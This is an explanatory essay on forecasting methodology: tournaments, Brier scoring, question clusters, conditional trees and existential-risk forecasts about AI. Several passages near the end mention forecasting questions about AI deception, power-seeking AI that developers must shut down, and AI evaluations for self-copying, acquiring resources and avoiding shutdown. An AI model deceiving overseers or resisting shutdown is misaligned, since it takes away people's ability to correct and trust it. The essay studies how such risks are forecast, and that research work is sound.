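# The Trade-off Between Rigor and Relevance in Forecasting Policy and Existential Risk

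## Why precise forecasting questions miss what policymakers ask

Forecasting research faces a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Researchers can measure how well people predict the future only by asking about precisely defined events whose outcomes will be known fairly soon. Governments mostly want to know about things that are vague, distant or hypothetical, as do people who study existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run forecasting studies since the 1980s, and his co-authors have proposed several ways to ease the trade-off.

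*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, *Foreign Affairs*, 2020) uses China as an example. A good forecaster can estimate the chance that a skirmish with the Chinese navy in the South China Sea will kill at least two Americans by December 31. But policymakers want to know how far China will threaten US interests over the coming years and decades. Nobody can score an answer to that question, because "threaten" and "interests" have no exact definition.

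### How a tournament scores a forecast

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for specified events, and the organizers score those forecasts once the outcomes are known. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded the best-known tournaments, which ran for four years and covered more than 400 questions. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its top performers were the "superforecasters", generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) reported that superforecasters could forecast events 400 days ahead about as accurately as regular participants could 80 days ahead.

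Before the organizers can score a forecast, they have to resolve the question, which means settling it by criteria they stated in advance. One check on those criteria is the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who knew the whole future could answer it without asking what it means. The test rules out "Will I fall in love?" but allows "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?"

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is (f − x)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance. If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If it doesn't, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25. (This version runs from 0 to 1. Brier's original adds the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no",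 so its numbers are twice as large.)

Forecasters do best under this rule by reporting what they actually believe. Someone who thinks the true chance is p, but reports f, expects a score of

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The forecaster cannot control p(1 − p), and (f − p)² is zero only when f equals p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". But if the outcome x is never recorded, the forecast cannot be scored, and forecasters lose both the incentive to be honest and the feedback they need to improve.

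### The dilemma

In the 2015 class Tetlock described rigorous questions as ones that people can resolve within a set time and with no room for debate. Relevant questions concern the stability of the eurozone, say, or Vladimir Putin's geopolitical intentions, and he said flatly that these cannot go into a tournament. Written out, the argument is short:

1. To score forecasters, organizers need questions with clear terms and prompt answers.
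2. The large questions about policy and existential risk lack clear terms, prompt answers, or both.
3. So the questions that organizers can score are seldom the ones people most want answered.

Questions can be hard to resolve for different reasons, which call for different remedies. The China question is hard to resolve because its terms are vague. Waiting won't help, since people will still be arguing in 2050 about how threatening China turned out to be. Scoblic and Tetlock propose using a question cluster, a set of short-term questions chosen to show jointly which long-term scenario is emerging.

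Delay is a separate problem. Even if a researcher defined precisely what it would mean for AI to disrupt white-collar work by 2040, nobody would learn the answer in time to act on it. Conditional trees, which link a distant outcome to a branching chain of earlier events, are meant to provide some of the evidence sooner.

Policymakers also ask counterfactual questions. A minister who asks what a policy would achieve wants to compare the world with the policy to the world without it, and only one of them will ever exist. Conditional forecasts can fail to make that comparison, as Alexander (2026) shows in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Suppose forecasters agree that a bad economy in 2027 is more likely if the Democrats win the 2026 US elections. The conditional question can be resolved without establishing whether Democratic policies hurt the economy or an already bad economy helped the Democrats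 win.

If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. A Brier score for "humanity will be extinct by 2100" can therefore be computed only if the outcome x is 0, which makes the score f² for a forecast f. Forecasters get the best score by reporting zero, whatever they believe, so the scoring rule is no longer proper. For questions about extinction and counterfactuals, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for how closely they predict the forecasts of another skilled group.

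The second premise has clear exceptions. In the spring of 2011, it mattered a great deal whether Osama bin Laden was in a particular compound in Abbottabad, which is a very precise question. In late 2020, governments badly needed to know when a COVID-19 vaccine would be widely available, and forecasters gave a 68% chance that it would be by March 31, 2021. So the dilemma describes a tendency, and a decision-maker with an urgent, concrete question may not face it at all. More often, the scorable question covers only part of the problem. Forecasters can estimate whether Putin will give up power within two years, but a tournament could not score their forecasts of what his departure would mean for relations with the United States.

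The first premise also has exceptions, since researchers can wait for distant questions to resolve. Scoblic and Tetlock overstated the evidence when they wrote that even the best forecasters do little better than random guessing three to five years out. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, point out that Tetlock's 2005 study of expert judgment had no data on whether forecasting becomes futile beyond that range. They then scored some forecasts that he had collected in 1988 and 1997, over horizons of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists averaged a Brier score of 0.034 on which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, compared with 0.057 for non-specialists. Specialists also beat a baseline that used the actual frequency of such changes, which forecasters could not have known in advance. On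 border changes and secessions, they did no better than non-specialists (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew with time about two and a half times as fast as on the nuclear questions.

These are small samples, 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the researchers deliberately picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance. Still, forecasters apparently have some foresight even 25 years ahead, though policymakers would have to wait that long to confirm it.

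Meanwhile, scorable forecasts have become cheap. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional tournament questions, which used to take a team of superforecasters weeks and thousands of dollars to answer. The choice of question now matters more, because a government can buy accurate answers to many questions that don't help it.

### Trivial pursuits and tail risks

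Critics have called the early tournaments games of trivial pursuits. Tetlock, putting the critics' case, has compared them to a drunkard who looks for his keys under the lamppost because the light is better there. His partial answer is that Spanish bond yields, for example, are weak evidence about the survival of the eurozone, and enough weak evidence can tip a debate. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock add that governments may not need visionaries. If governments adjust policy in small steps, people who update their beliefs well over a short range could be enough. But this works only if the events being forecast are real precursors of the catastrophe and suggest something people can do about it, and accuracy scores don't measure either of these.

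Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, made a more fundamental complaint in a 2022 paper, in which he and his co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade." They argued that it tries to assess extreme risks with sports-like tournaments when it should use extreme value theory, the statistics of rare, very large events. Wars and pandemics have fat tails, so a single event can outweigh all the others combined. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers fairly restate the worry that a 10% gain in accuracy about next year's global temperature is useless if forecasters miss a one-in-10,000 chance of a sudden 3°C jump.

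The arithmetic of the Brier score supports Taleb. If the true chance of a disaster is 1% and a forecaster puts it at 0.1%, the forecast is wrong by a factor of ten, yet by the formula above the error adds only (0.001 − 0.01)² = 0.000081 to the forecaster's average score. Even if the disaster happens, this forecaster scores 0.998, close to the 0.980 of a colleague who correctly said 1%. A logarithmic rule, which gives a penalty of −ln(f) when the event happens, separates the two better (6.9 against 4.6), and Tetlock, Lu and Mellers agree that tail risks need rules of that sort. But no rule can do much to tell such forecasters apart until some disasters have happened.

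Their main reply is that the tournaments were not designed to measure tail risk. IARPA wanted better answers to near-term geopolitical questions, and its question writers aimed for events between 10% and 90% likely. They also distinguish accuracy from caution. Anyone who runs an alarm has to trade missed threats against false alarms, but better forecasting means fewer false alarms for the same share of threats caught. In their illustration, when both groups catch half of the real threats, superforecasters raise false alarms in 16% of the harmless cases and regular forecasters in 31%. Taleb's advice concerns how many false alarms to accept, so a government could follow it and improve its forecasting at the same time.

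They also argue that Taleb's group itself sets aside "frivolous" claims of risk, and that separating frivolous claims from serious ones requires a judgment of probability, even if nobody writes down a number. It seems to me that the strongest point on either side is hard to put in context without this argument.

People will keep making probability judgments about extreme events, but that doesn't show that anyone makes them well. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers concede that nobody had tested whether superforecasting methods work on tail risks, and they see good statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink toward zero as events get rarer.

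### Does short-term skill vouch for long-term judgment?

Ordinary tournaments might still help indirectly. If the people who do best on short-term questions also hold distinctive views about the distant future, policymakers would have some reason to trust those views.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock works with, looked into this with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June through October 2022, it brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, mostly specialists in particular risks. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then debated in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, then debated again in mixed groups and submitted new forecasts. Many participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that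 made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The two camps disagreed most about AI. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence methodically. They suggest that people look for confirmation of what they already believe, especially when they don't expect a score to embarrass them soon. As evidence, they report that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run.

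By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) checked the answers in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* and found that both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
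|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

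The institute also compared each person's short-run accuracy with their views on long-run risk, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the participants' scores were bunched together and several of the questions depended on the same surge in AI. A longer test might find a link. For now, a policymaker has no good reason to use these scores to choose between 0.38% and 3%.

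One of the questions due in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The organizers used Bostrom's judgment to make a large question scorable. A clairvoyant could answer the result easily, but only because it is now about Bostrom's opinion rather than whether AGI exists.

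Later forecasts about AI went wrong in the same direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

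Todd's list is partly a review of his own predictions, and many of the misses share one cause, so they shouldn't count as many separate failures. But these were precise questions with answers due within a year or two, the kind that suits a tournament, and a strong record in geopolitics did not carry over to them. That is a reason to be cautious about relying on the same record for forecasts to 2100. The misses don't vindicate the specialists' 3% either. Fast progress on benchmarks is evidence about how soon very capable AI will arrive, but the chance of extinction also depends on what people and AI systems do afterward, which none of the AI questions in the table covered.

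## Question clusters as signposts for long-term scenarios

Scoblic and Tetlock's question clusters combine probabilistic forecasting and scenario planning, two methods that usually compete. Scenario planners describe several plausible futures without giving any of them a probability, so that decision-makers can test their plans against each. The practice grew out of nuclear strategy after the Second World War, when analysts had no past nuclear wars to learn from. The RAND Corporation, a think tank that the US Air Force had set up, first tried to calculate a strategy anyway. Under its model, the Air Force would have swamped Soviet air defenses with aging turboprop bombers that carried no bombs. Herman Kahn, a physicist and mathematician at RAND, suggested that imagined case histories could stand in for the missing experience.

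Planners now often take the extreme values of two large uncertainties, which gives a two-by-two grid of four futures, and then work out how the world could have reached each one. A 2020 RAND report on Chinese strategy described four futures for 2050 that roughly fit such a grid, with political leadership and the economy each either strong or weak. "Triumphant China" dominates the world in most domains, "Ascendant China" is the leading power in Asia and some other regions, "Stagnant China" has low growth and social unrest, and "Imploding China" faces a crisis that threatens its existence.

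Scoblic and Tetlock object that these futures cover rise, fall and everything in between. A government could look for policies that work in all four, but hedging is expensive, and officials would like to know which future is most likely. The stories are a poor guide to that, because added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. Tetlock gives the example of a flood that kills at least 1,000 people somewhere in North America in the next 30 years. Such a flood caused by an earthquake breaking a dam makes a better story, but it cannot be more likely than such a flood from any cause. A single forecast avoids this problem but covers only one event.

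In a question cluster, the answers to short-term questions are signposts to one of the imagined futures. Scoblic and Tetlock have two rules for choosing the questions. Each one should be diagnostic, meaning that the event is clearly more likely, or clearly less likely, if the scenario is on its way. And the questions should overlap as little as possible, so that each answer adds something new. Their cluster for Triumphant China included these:

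- Will China have de facto control of Itu Aba, an island in the South China Sea that Taiwan holds, on December 31, 2020?
- Will China's GDP grow by more than 10% in 2023?
- When will the China Global Television Network have a larger weekly audience in Africa than Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster?

Both questions with deadlines resolved "no." Taiwan still held Itu Aba at the end of 2020, and China's official growth figure for 2023 was a little over 5%. The television question has no deadline, but it is no longer a useful signpost. The Trump administration took most of Voice of America's programming off the air in March 2025, so the Chinese network could now pull ahead without gaining any viewers.

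### How far a signpost should move a forecast

In his 2015 class, Tetlock suggested combining signposts by their likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the signpost if the scenario is under way, divided by the probability of seeing it if not:

LR = P(signpost | scenario) / P(signpost | no scenario).

When the signpost appears, analysts multiply the odds of the scenario by this ratio. Suppose they give a scenario a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then see three signposts with likelihood ratios of 2, 1.5 and 1.5. (These numbers, and the others in this part, are invented.) If the signposts are independent, the new odds are

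(1/9) × 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1/2,

or a probability of 33%. But suppose a single cause, such as a change of leadership in Beijing, produced all three. Once analysts have counted the strongest signpost, the other two add nothing. The odds rise only to 2/9, which is a probability of about 18%.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, Tetlock makes the same point about advisers. If several advisers all say 70% because they have read the same report, the best estimate stays near 70%. If they all say 70% but one relies on satellite images, another on informants and a third on codebreaking, the best estimate should be higher than 70%.

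Signposts of the same scenario will usually be correlated, because the scenario makes all of them more likely. Multiplying the ratios is still correct as long as the signposts are independent once we know whether the scenario is under way. Experts told to pick questions with low correlations to each other could throw out good signposts if they take the instruction literally.

A "no" can be much weaker evidence than a "yes". Suppose Chinese growth above 10% has a 2% chance if China is on the way to triumph and a 1% chance otherwise. A "yes" would double the odds of the scenario, but a "no" would multiply them by only 0.98/0.99, lowering a 10% probability to 9.9%. The "no" answers to both dated China questions are probably also very weak evidence against Triumphant China, because a country could be on its way to dominance by 2050 without seizing an island within three months of the article's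 publication or growing at 10% a year.

In a more extreme example from Karger and colleagues, a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would sharply raise the risk of nuclear extinction, but they put its chance below 0.001%, so forecasters would almost certainly learn nothing from a question about it. Naval skirmishes that kill a few people in the South China Sea are far more likely, perhaps 1% to 10%, but would barely change the long-run risk. Good questions have to be about events that fall between these two in both likelihood and effect on long-run risk.

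Scoblic and Tetlock think the greatest advantage of a cluster is that analysts can act before anything has happened, because the forecasts move first. They imagine top forecasters raising the chance that China takes Itu Aba from 10% to 20%, which the US Navy would want to know at once. The effect on the long-term scenario is much smaller. Suppose Triumphant China has a 30% chance if China takes the island and an 8% chance if it doesn't. The overall probability is then

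0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 8% = 10.2% before the change, and

0.20 × 30% + 0.80 × 8% = 12.4% after it.

The probability of the signpost has doubled, and the probability of the scenario has moved by 2.2 percentage points. This signpost, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.8, is also better than any of the three in the earlier example. Scoblic and Tetlock accept that one such change shouldn't settle the debate about China. They would reconsider US strategy if forecasts across the whole cluster moved the same way.

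### Foretell and the measurement of surprise

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, tried a simplified version of the idea in 2020. Its pilot project, Foretell, had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) set out three scenarios for 2025. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance," US–China tensions rise and the AI industry booms. In "Virtually Integrated," the industry booms while tensions ease. In "Domestic & Securitized," tensions rise and the industry declines. They left out the fourth combination, in which tensions ease and the industry declines, after experts told them it was unlikely.

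The method had five steps:

1. Break each scenario down into predictors, the near-term trends that would lead to it. Rising US–China tensions were one.
2. Choose metrics for each predictor. For tensions, these were US–China trade, the share of O visas (for people of extraordinary ability) going to Chinese nationals, American opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace.
3. Collect the past values of each metric and ask the crowd to forecast future ones.
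4. Compare the crowd's forecast with a statistical projection of the past trend.
5. Combine the results.

The comparison in step 4 gives a number called trend departure:

trend departure = (crowd forecast − historical projection) / width of the projection's 95% confidence interval.

The division puts steady and erratic metrics on one scale, so the result measures surprise. The same formula works for past data. In 2019, US–China trade came to $560 billion, which was $109 billion below the projection. The confidence interval was $71 billion wide, so the departure was 109/71, or about 1.5. For 2021 the crowd forecast $505 billion, $142 billion below the projection. By then the strange 2019 figure had widened the interval to $156 billion, so the larger gap gave a smaller departure, 0.9. (Page and colleagues counted a fall in trade as positive, because it points toward tension.)

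The other three metrics scored 1.1 for visas, 0.5 for public opinion and 0 for airspace. The unweighted average of all four gave a tensions score of 0.6. If trade had counted for half of the total and airspace for a tenth, the score would have been 0.8.

Page and colleagues chose not to average again to get one number for each scenario. With so few metrics, they thought, a second round would magnify errors in the choice and weighting of predictors without adding insight. Their data support this concern. Remote jobs for software engineers, a predictor of Virtually Integrated, had jumped during the pandemic and had a trend departure of 5.2, while no other predictor went above 0.6. A plain average would have given Virtually Integrated about 0.9 and Tense Economic-Security Balance about 0.3, reversing their conclusion from the same table that the two high-tension scenarios were the likely ones.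 The average also would not have been a probability. To get one, they would have needed to estimate how likely each departure was under each scenario.

Their reading of the table held up fairly well. By 2025 tensions were high and the AI industry was booming, as in the Tense Economic-Security Balance scenario, which the data had mildly favored. But this was one correct pick from three options, and many people in 2020 who hadn't used an index also expected relations with China to get worse.

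The crowd expected trade in 2021 to fall $142 billion short of the historical projection, but it reached about $657 billion, roughly $10 billion above the projection. Trade then hit a record in 2022, the same year that Washington imposed sweeping controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which suggests that trade was a poor measure of tensions. More accurate forecasters would have predicted trade better, but they would not have fixed the choice of metric.

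The project moved from CSET to the University of Maryland in 2022 under the name INFER, and later to RAND, where Kahn had written his scenarios.

### An AI cluster from 2015

One of the earliest clusters is now a decade old, so its signposts can be checked. Its scenario was a "4th Industrial Revolution," in which rapid advances in AI severely disrupt white-collar labor markets by about 2040. According to Karger and colleagues, experts nominated early warning signs in 2015 and sought ones that correlated strongly with the outcome and weakly with each other. *How Much Better Can We Get When We Get Serious* (Tetlock, 2016) shows five signposts with dates.

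| Signpost | What happened |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, against the champion Lee Sedol, 2016 | AlphaGo won 4–1 in March 2016 |
| Driverless Uber cars in Las Vegas, 2017 | No. Another company, Zoox, opened a driverless service there in September 2025 |
| IBM's Watson against the best medical diagnostician, 2017 | No such contest took place |
| Half of accounting jobs automated by 2020 | No. The US had about 1.4 million accountants and auditors, as it did in 2016 |
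| Robotics industry above $155 billion in 2020 | Depends on what counts as the robotics industry |

AlphaGo's victory surprised most AI experts, who had thought it was another 15 to 20 years away, according to CNA, a US defense research organization. Driverless cars, by contrast, were slower to arrive than expected. By 2019, the roboticist Rodney Brooks noted, executives were backing off their earlier predictions.

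An analyst who added up the results at the end of 2020 would have found one clear "yes," three "no" answers and a question that fails the clairvoyance test. The analyst would naturally have concluded that AI was reaching the workplace more slowly than expected, which was true of cars and accounting. The experts had chosen plausible signs of an AI revolution, but none of the five covered language models, which could already write fluent text in 2020 and soon became the main reason to expect disruption of office work.

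As of late 2026, the labor-market outcome is still open. Economists disagree about whether AI explains weak hiring of young people into exposed office jobs, and Todd's review found that forecasters had been right not to expect large effects on employment yet. The "no" on accounting jobs fits that record. AlphaGo was a good sign of what AI would be able to do, but it was poor evidence about whether employers would adopt the technology and then decide to hire fewer people.

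Tetlock had already warned against fixed lists in 2015, saying that early warning indicators have to be "rolling," with updates every year, because foresight fades over several years. RAND's forecasters in the 1960s expected permanent lunar bases and a single cure for cancer by now, and missed the internet, the rise of China and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Annual updates would have let someone add language models to the AI cluster by 2020, but they would also have made the cluster harder to evaluate, since its authors could have kept replacing the signposts that failed.

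### Choosing signposts by hunch

The main objection to clusters, which Karger and colleagues concede, is that experts choose the signposts by hunch. They say the AI cluster looks insightful, but that "face validity is not enough" and nobody has an objective way to check whether the experts chose well. Cluster organizers are therefore in no better position than the organizers of the early tournaments, who also relied on their own judgment of which questions mattered.

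The political scientist Margaret Levi made a related point in the 2015 class. A cluster on Chinese aggression might include defense spending, fishing rights and clashes around disputed islands. Levi said each event could have its own local cause, and together they might not show that China had become more aggressive. Tetlock agreed that they might not, and claimed only that they would tip the debate one way or the other. His answer is fair if the likelihood ratios are roughly right, but those ratios are also expert guesses.

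People other than the forecasters might be better at guessing which questions matter. Tetlock and Gardner, in *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It*, treat asking good questions as a separate skill from answering them. Their example is the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman, who asked before the 2003 invasion whether Iraq was the way it was because of Saddam Hussein, or the other way round. This was the right question, even though Friedman supported the war and his forecasting record is impossible to reconstruct. Ideally, Tetlock would have rival pundits nominate the questions and declare in advance how far each answer would change their minds. This would stop them from revising their likelihood ratios after seeing the answers, though the ratios could still be wrong.

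Clusters also resemble an older practice with a mixed record. In the early 1960s, US intelligence listed actions, such as large troop maneuvers, that might precede an attack by the Soviet Union, China or their allies. Scoblic and Tetlock object that people who have imagined a scenario tend to find evidence for it, and that analysts are bad at telling which events matter. To support the second objection, they cite a study of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s, which found that diplomats often misjudged the historical importance of what they reported.

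They argue that clusters reduce both problems. Exact wording prevents later disputes about what counts as a large maneuver. A varied set of questions limits the damage from any one bad signpost. And if analysts choose questions for their diagnostic value, they will include some that could disprove the scenario, which counters confirmation bias.

That last reply is sound in principle, but the questions they offer for Triumphant China don't follow it. Each is about an event that would support the scenario if it happened, and the two with dates could barely count against the scenario if the events didn't happen. A better question would be about something a triumphant China would almost certainly achieve, such as growth of at least 3% a year through 2025. Suppose this had a 95% chance if the scenario was under way and a 70% chance otherwise. A "no" would then multiply the scenario's odds by 0.05/0.30,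 or one-sixth, and lower its probability from 10% to less than 2%.

To find questions like that one, analysts need some estimate of how much each answer would change people's minds, because exact wording and variety don't help. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues set out to measure this effect in *Conditional Trees*.

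## Conditional trees and how to measure a question's value

McCaslin and colleagues worked with conditional trees, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2022. To build one, people start from an ultimate question, the distant one they care about, and choose earlier events that would change its probability. Then they estimate how likely each event is, and how likely the final outcome would be with and without it. They therefore have to quantify how much each signpost matters, which people who assemble a question cluster can leave vague.

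In an example from Karger and colleagues, the first event is AI scoring above 70% on APPS, a large set of programming problems, by 2030. The next is annual global economic growth above 15% by 2045. The ultimate question is whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. The numbers are only illustrative.

| AI passes the software test? | Growth above 15%? | Chance of this path | Chance of catastrophe on it |
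|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (50%) | Yes (45%) | 22.5% | 20% |
| Yes (50%) | No (55%) | 27.5% | 8% |
| No (50%) | Yes (10%) | 5% | 5% |
| No (50%) | No (90%) | 45% | 1% |

If AI passes the test, the chance of catastrophe is 0.45 × 20% + 0.55 × 8% = 13.4%. If it fails, the chance is 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.4%. Passing and failing are equally likely, so the forecast before anyone knows the result is 7.4%.

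Karger and colleagues also drew an example of a bad tree, which starts with whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series. The probabilities that follow are the same whether the team wins or loses, so forecasters would learn nothing about AI from the result.

The software question has since resolved "yes." Anthropic reported a score of 70.2% for its Claude 3 Opus model in March 2024, about six years before the deadline. Anyone who held the beliefs in this tree should then have nearly doubled their estimate of the risk, from 7.4% to 13.4%. But the branch is labeled "AI is strong at software engineering," and Claude 3 Opus could solve self-contained exercises with automatic tests but could not do a software engineer's job. The tree also treats a pass in 2024 and a pass in 2029 as the same event, although the earlier one is surely better evidence of fast progress.

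### Two ways to score a question

Karger and colleagues score a branching question by its Evidence Ratio. For an early event A and a later outcome X, a panel of forecasters estimates the probability of X with and without A, and the ratio is

|mean P(X | A) − mean P(X | not A)| / (ε + average standard deviation).

The standard deviations measure how much the panel disagrees within each branch, and ε is a small constant that keeps the ratio finite if everyone agrees. If the panel's averages are 13.4% and 1.4%, with standard deviations of 6 and 2 percentage points, the ratio is about 12/4, or 3. For the Red Sox question, it would be close to zero.

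The formula leaves out how likely A is, so even an event as improbable as a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo could get an excellent score.

McCaslin and colleagues use a measure that takes this into account, which they call value of information (VOI). It relies on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a forecast moves from q to p, the divergence is

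KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

VOI is the average divergence over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each answer is. With c for the early event and U for the ultimate outcome,

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U | c)‖P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U | not c)‖P(U)).

No question can be worth more than learning U itself. That maximum is the entropy of the forecast q, −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which is large for a forecast near 50% and tiny for one near zero. McCaslin and colleagues therefore report VOI as a percentage of the maximum, which they interpret as the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average.

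In the AI tree, the divergence is 0.0216 if AI passes the software test and 0.0386 if it fails, so the VOI is 0.0301. The maximum VOI for a 7.4% forecast is 0.264, so the software question removes about 11% of the uncertainty. Learning the answer to the growth question as well would raise this to 15%. Even in this tree, which is an invented example of a good one, most of the uncertainty would remain in 2045.

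### What experts said would change their minds

To find good questions about AI, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts, most of whom were worried about AI. In interviews of about an hour, each person first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100. The interviewer then usually asked for events, each at least 10% likely, that would raise this probability a lot if they happened by 2030, 2050 or 2070. A team of question writers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

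Eight superforecasters, who on average put the risk of extinction at 0.25%, judged the questions at about a minute each. They then spent around 20 minutes each on a smaller set, which included 13 of the 75. They also rated ten of the most popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts, who on average put the risk at 16.8%, rated random selections from a similar list. The table shows some of the results as percentages of the maximum VOI.

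| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is inadequate (by 2050) | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems bar many people from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs (by 2030) | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (to 2030) | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers have to shut down an expensive AI that seeks power (by 2050) | 1.59% | 3.00% |
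| No AGI exists that experts consider aligned, meaning that it does what people intend (by 2070) | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Best platform question: OpenAI says it has solved the alignment of superintelligence (by mid-2027) | 0.28% | Not asked |

Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the platform questions (p = .025). For questions due later, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

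This is weaker support for the method than it sounds. The same superforecasters had helped choose the finalists in the one-minute round, whereas the platform questions were just popular ones, and some were about topics like AI-made films. One forecaster also had a large effect on the average. They gave the event in the second row of the table a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their extinction forecast from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That made the question worth 25% of the maximum for them, compared with an average of about 0.5% for the other seven. Without that one answer, the ninefold advantage falls to about sixfold.

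The interviews still found questions that these forecasters thought were more useful than the existing ones. But the best question would remove only 6.34% of their uncertainty on average, and that average also depends on one forecaster's strong opinion.

The question about aligned AGI shows how much a question's value depends on who is asked. Experts rated it far more valuable than the other questions, and would see more danger if aligned AGI did not exist by 2070. Superforecasters on average would see less danger, perhaps because they would infer that nobody had built AGI at all.

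At least one of the 2030 questions, about deceptive AI, appears to have met its criteria already. The superforecasters thought it 32% likely to resolve "yes." McCaslin and colleagues summarize it as developers or experts concluding, after a costly incident, that a top lab's system behaved deceptively. The full criteria are looser and require only that a top lab publicly report that one of its leading systems engaged in deceptive behavior. In September 2024, a month after the study came out, OpenAI reported that a monitor had flagged about 0.8% of its o1-preview model's answers as deceptive. The superforecasters had said a "yes" would on average triple their estimate of the risk, but they were probably imagining something worse than what OpenAI reported.

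The question about deep-learning revenue cannot resolve "yes" before 2030, because revenue has to double over every two-year period until then. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown much faster than that, but the question depends on market researchers' estimates for the whole field.

### Looking for what divides the two camps

A related project looked for questions that would narrow disagreements. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of structured debate in April and May 2023 between 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, the concerned group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some participants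 attributed their changes to outside events, such as governments' reactions to GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so their disagreement wasn't simply a misunderstanding.

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes," events by 2030 that would change people's minds, and collected forecasts on the most promising. To compare these cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues used a second measure, value of discrimination (VOD), which is two people's current disagreement minus the disagreement they expect to have once they know whether the event happened. If VOD is positive, finding out should bring them closer together.

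The best crux for this purpose was whether METR, an organization that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If it did, the median skeptic would raise their forecast from about 0.1% to 1%. If not, the concerned group would worry slightly less. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

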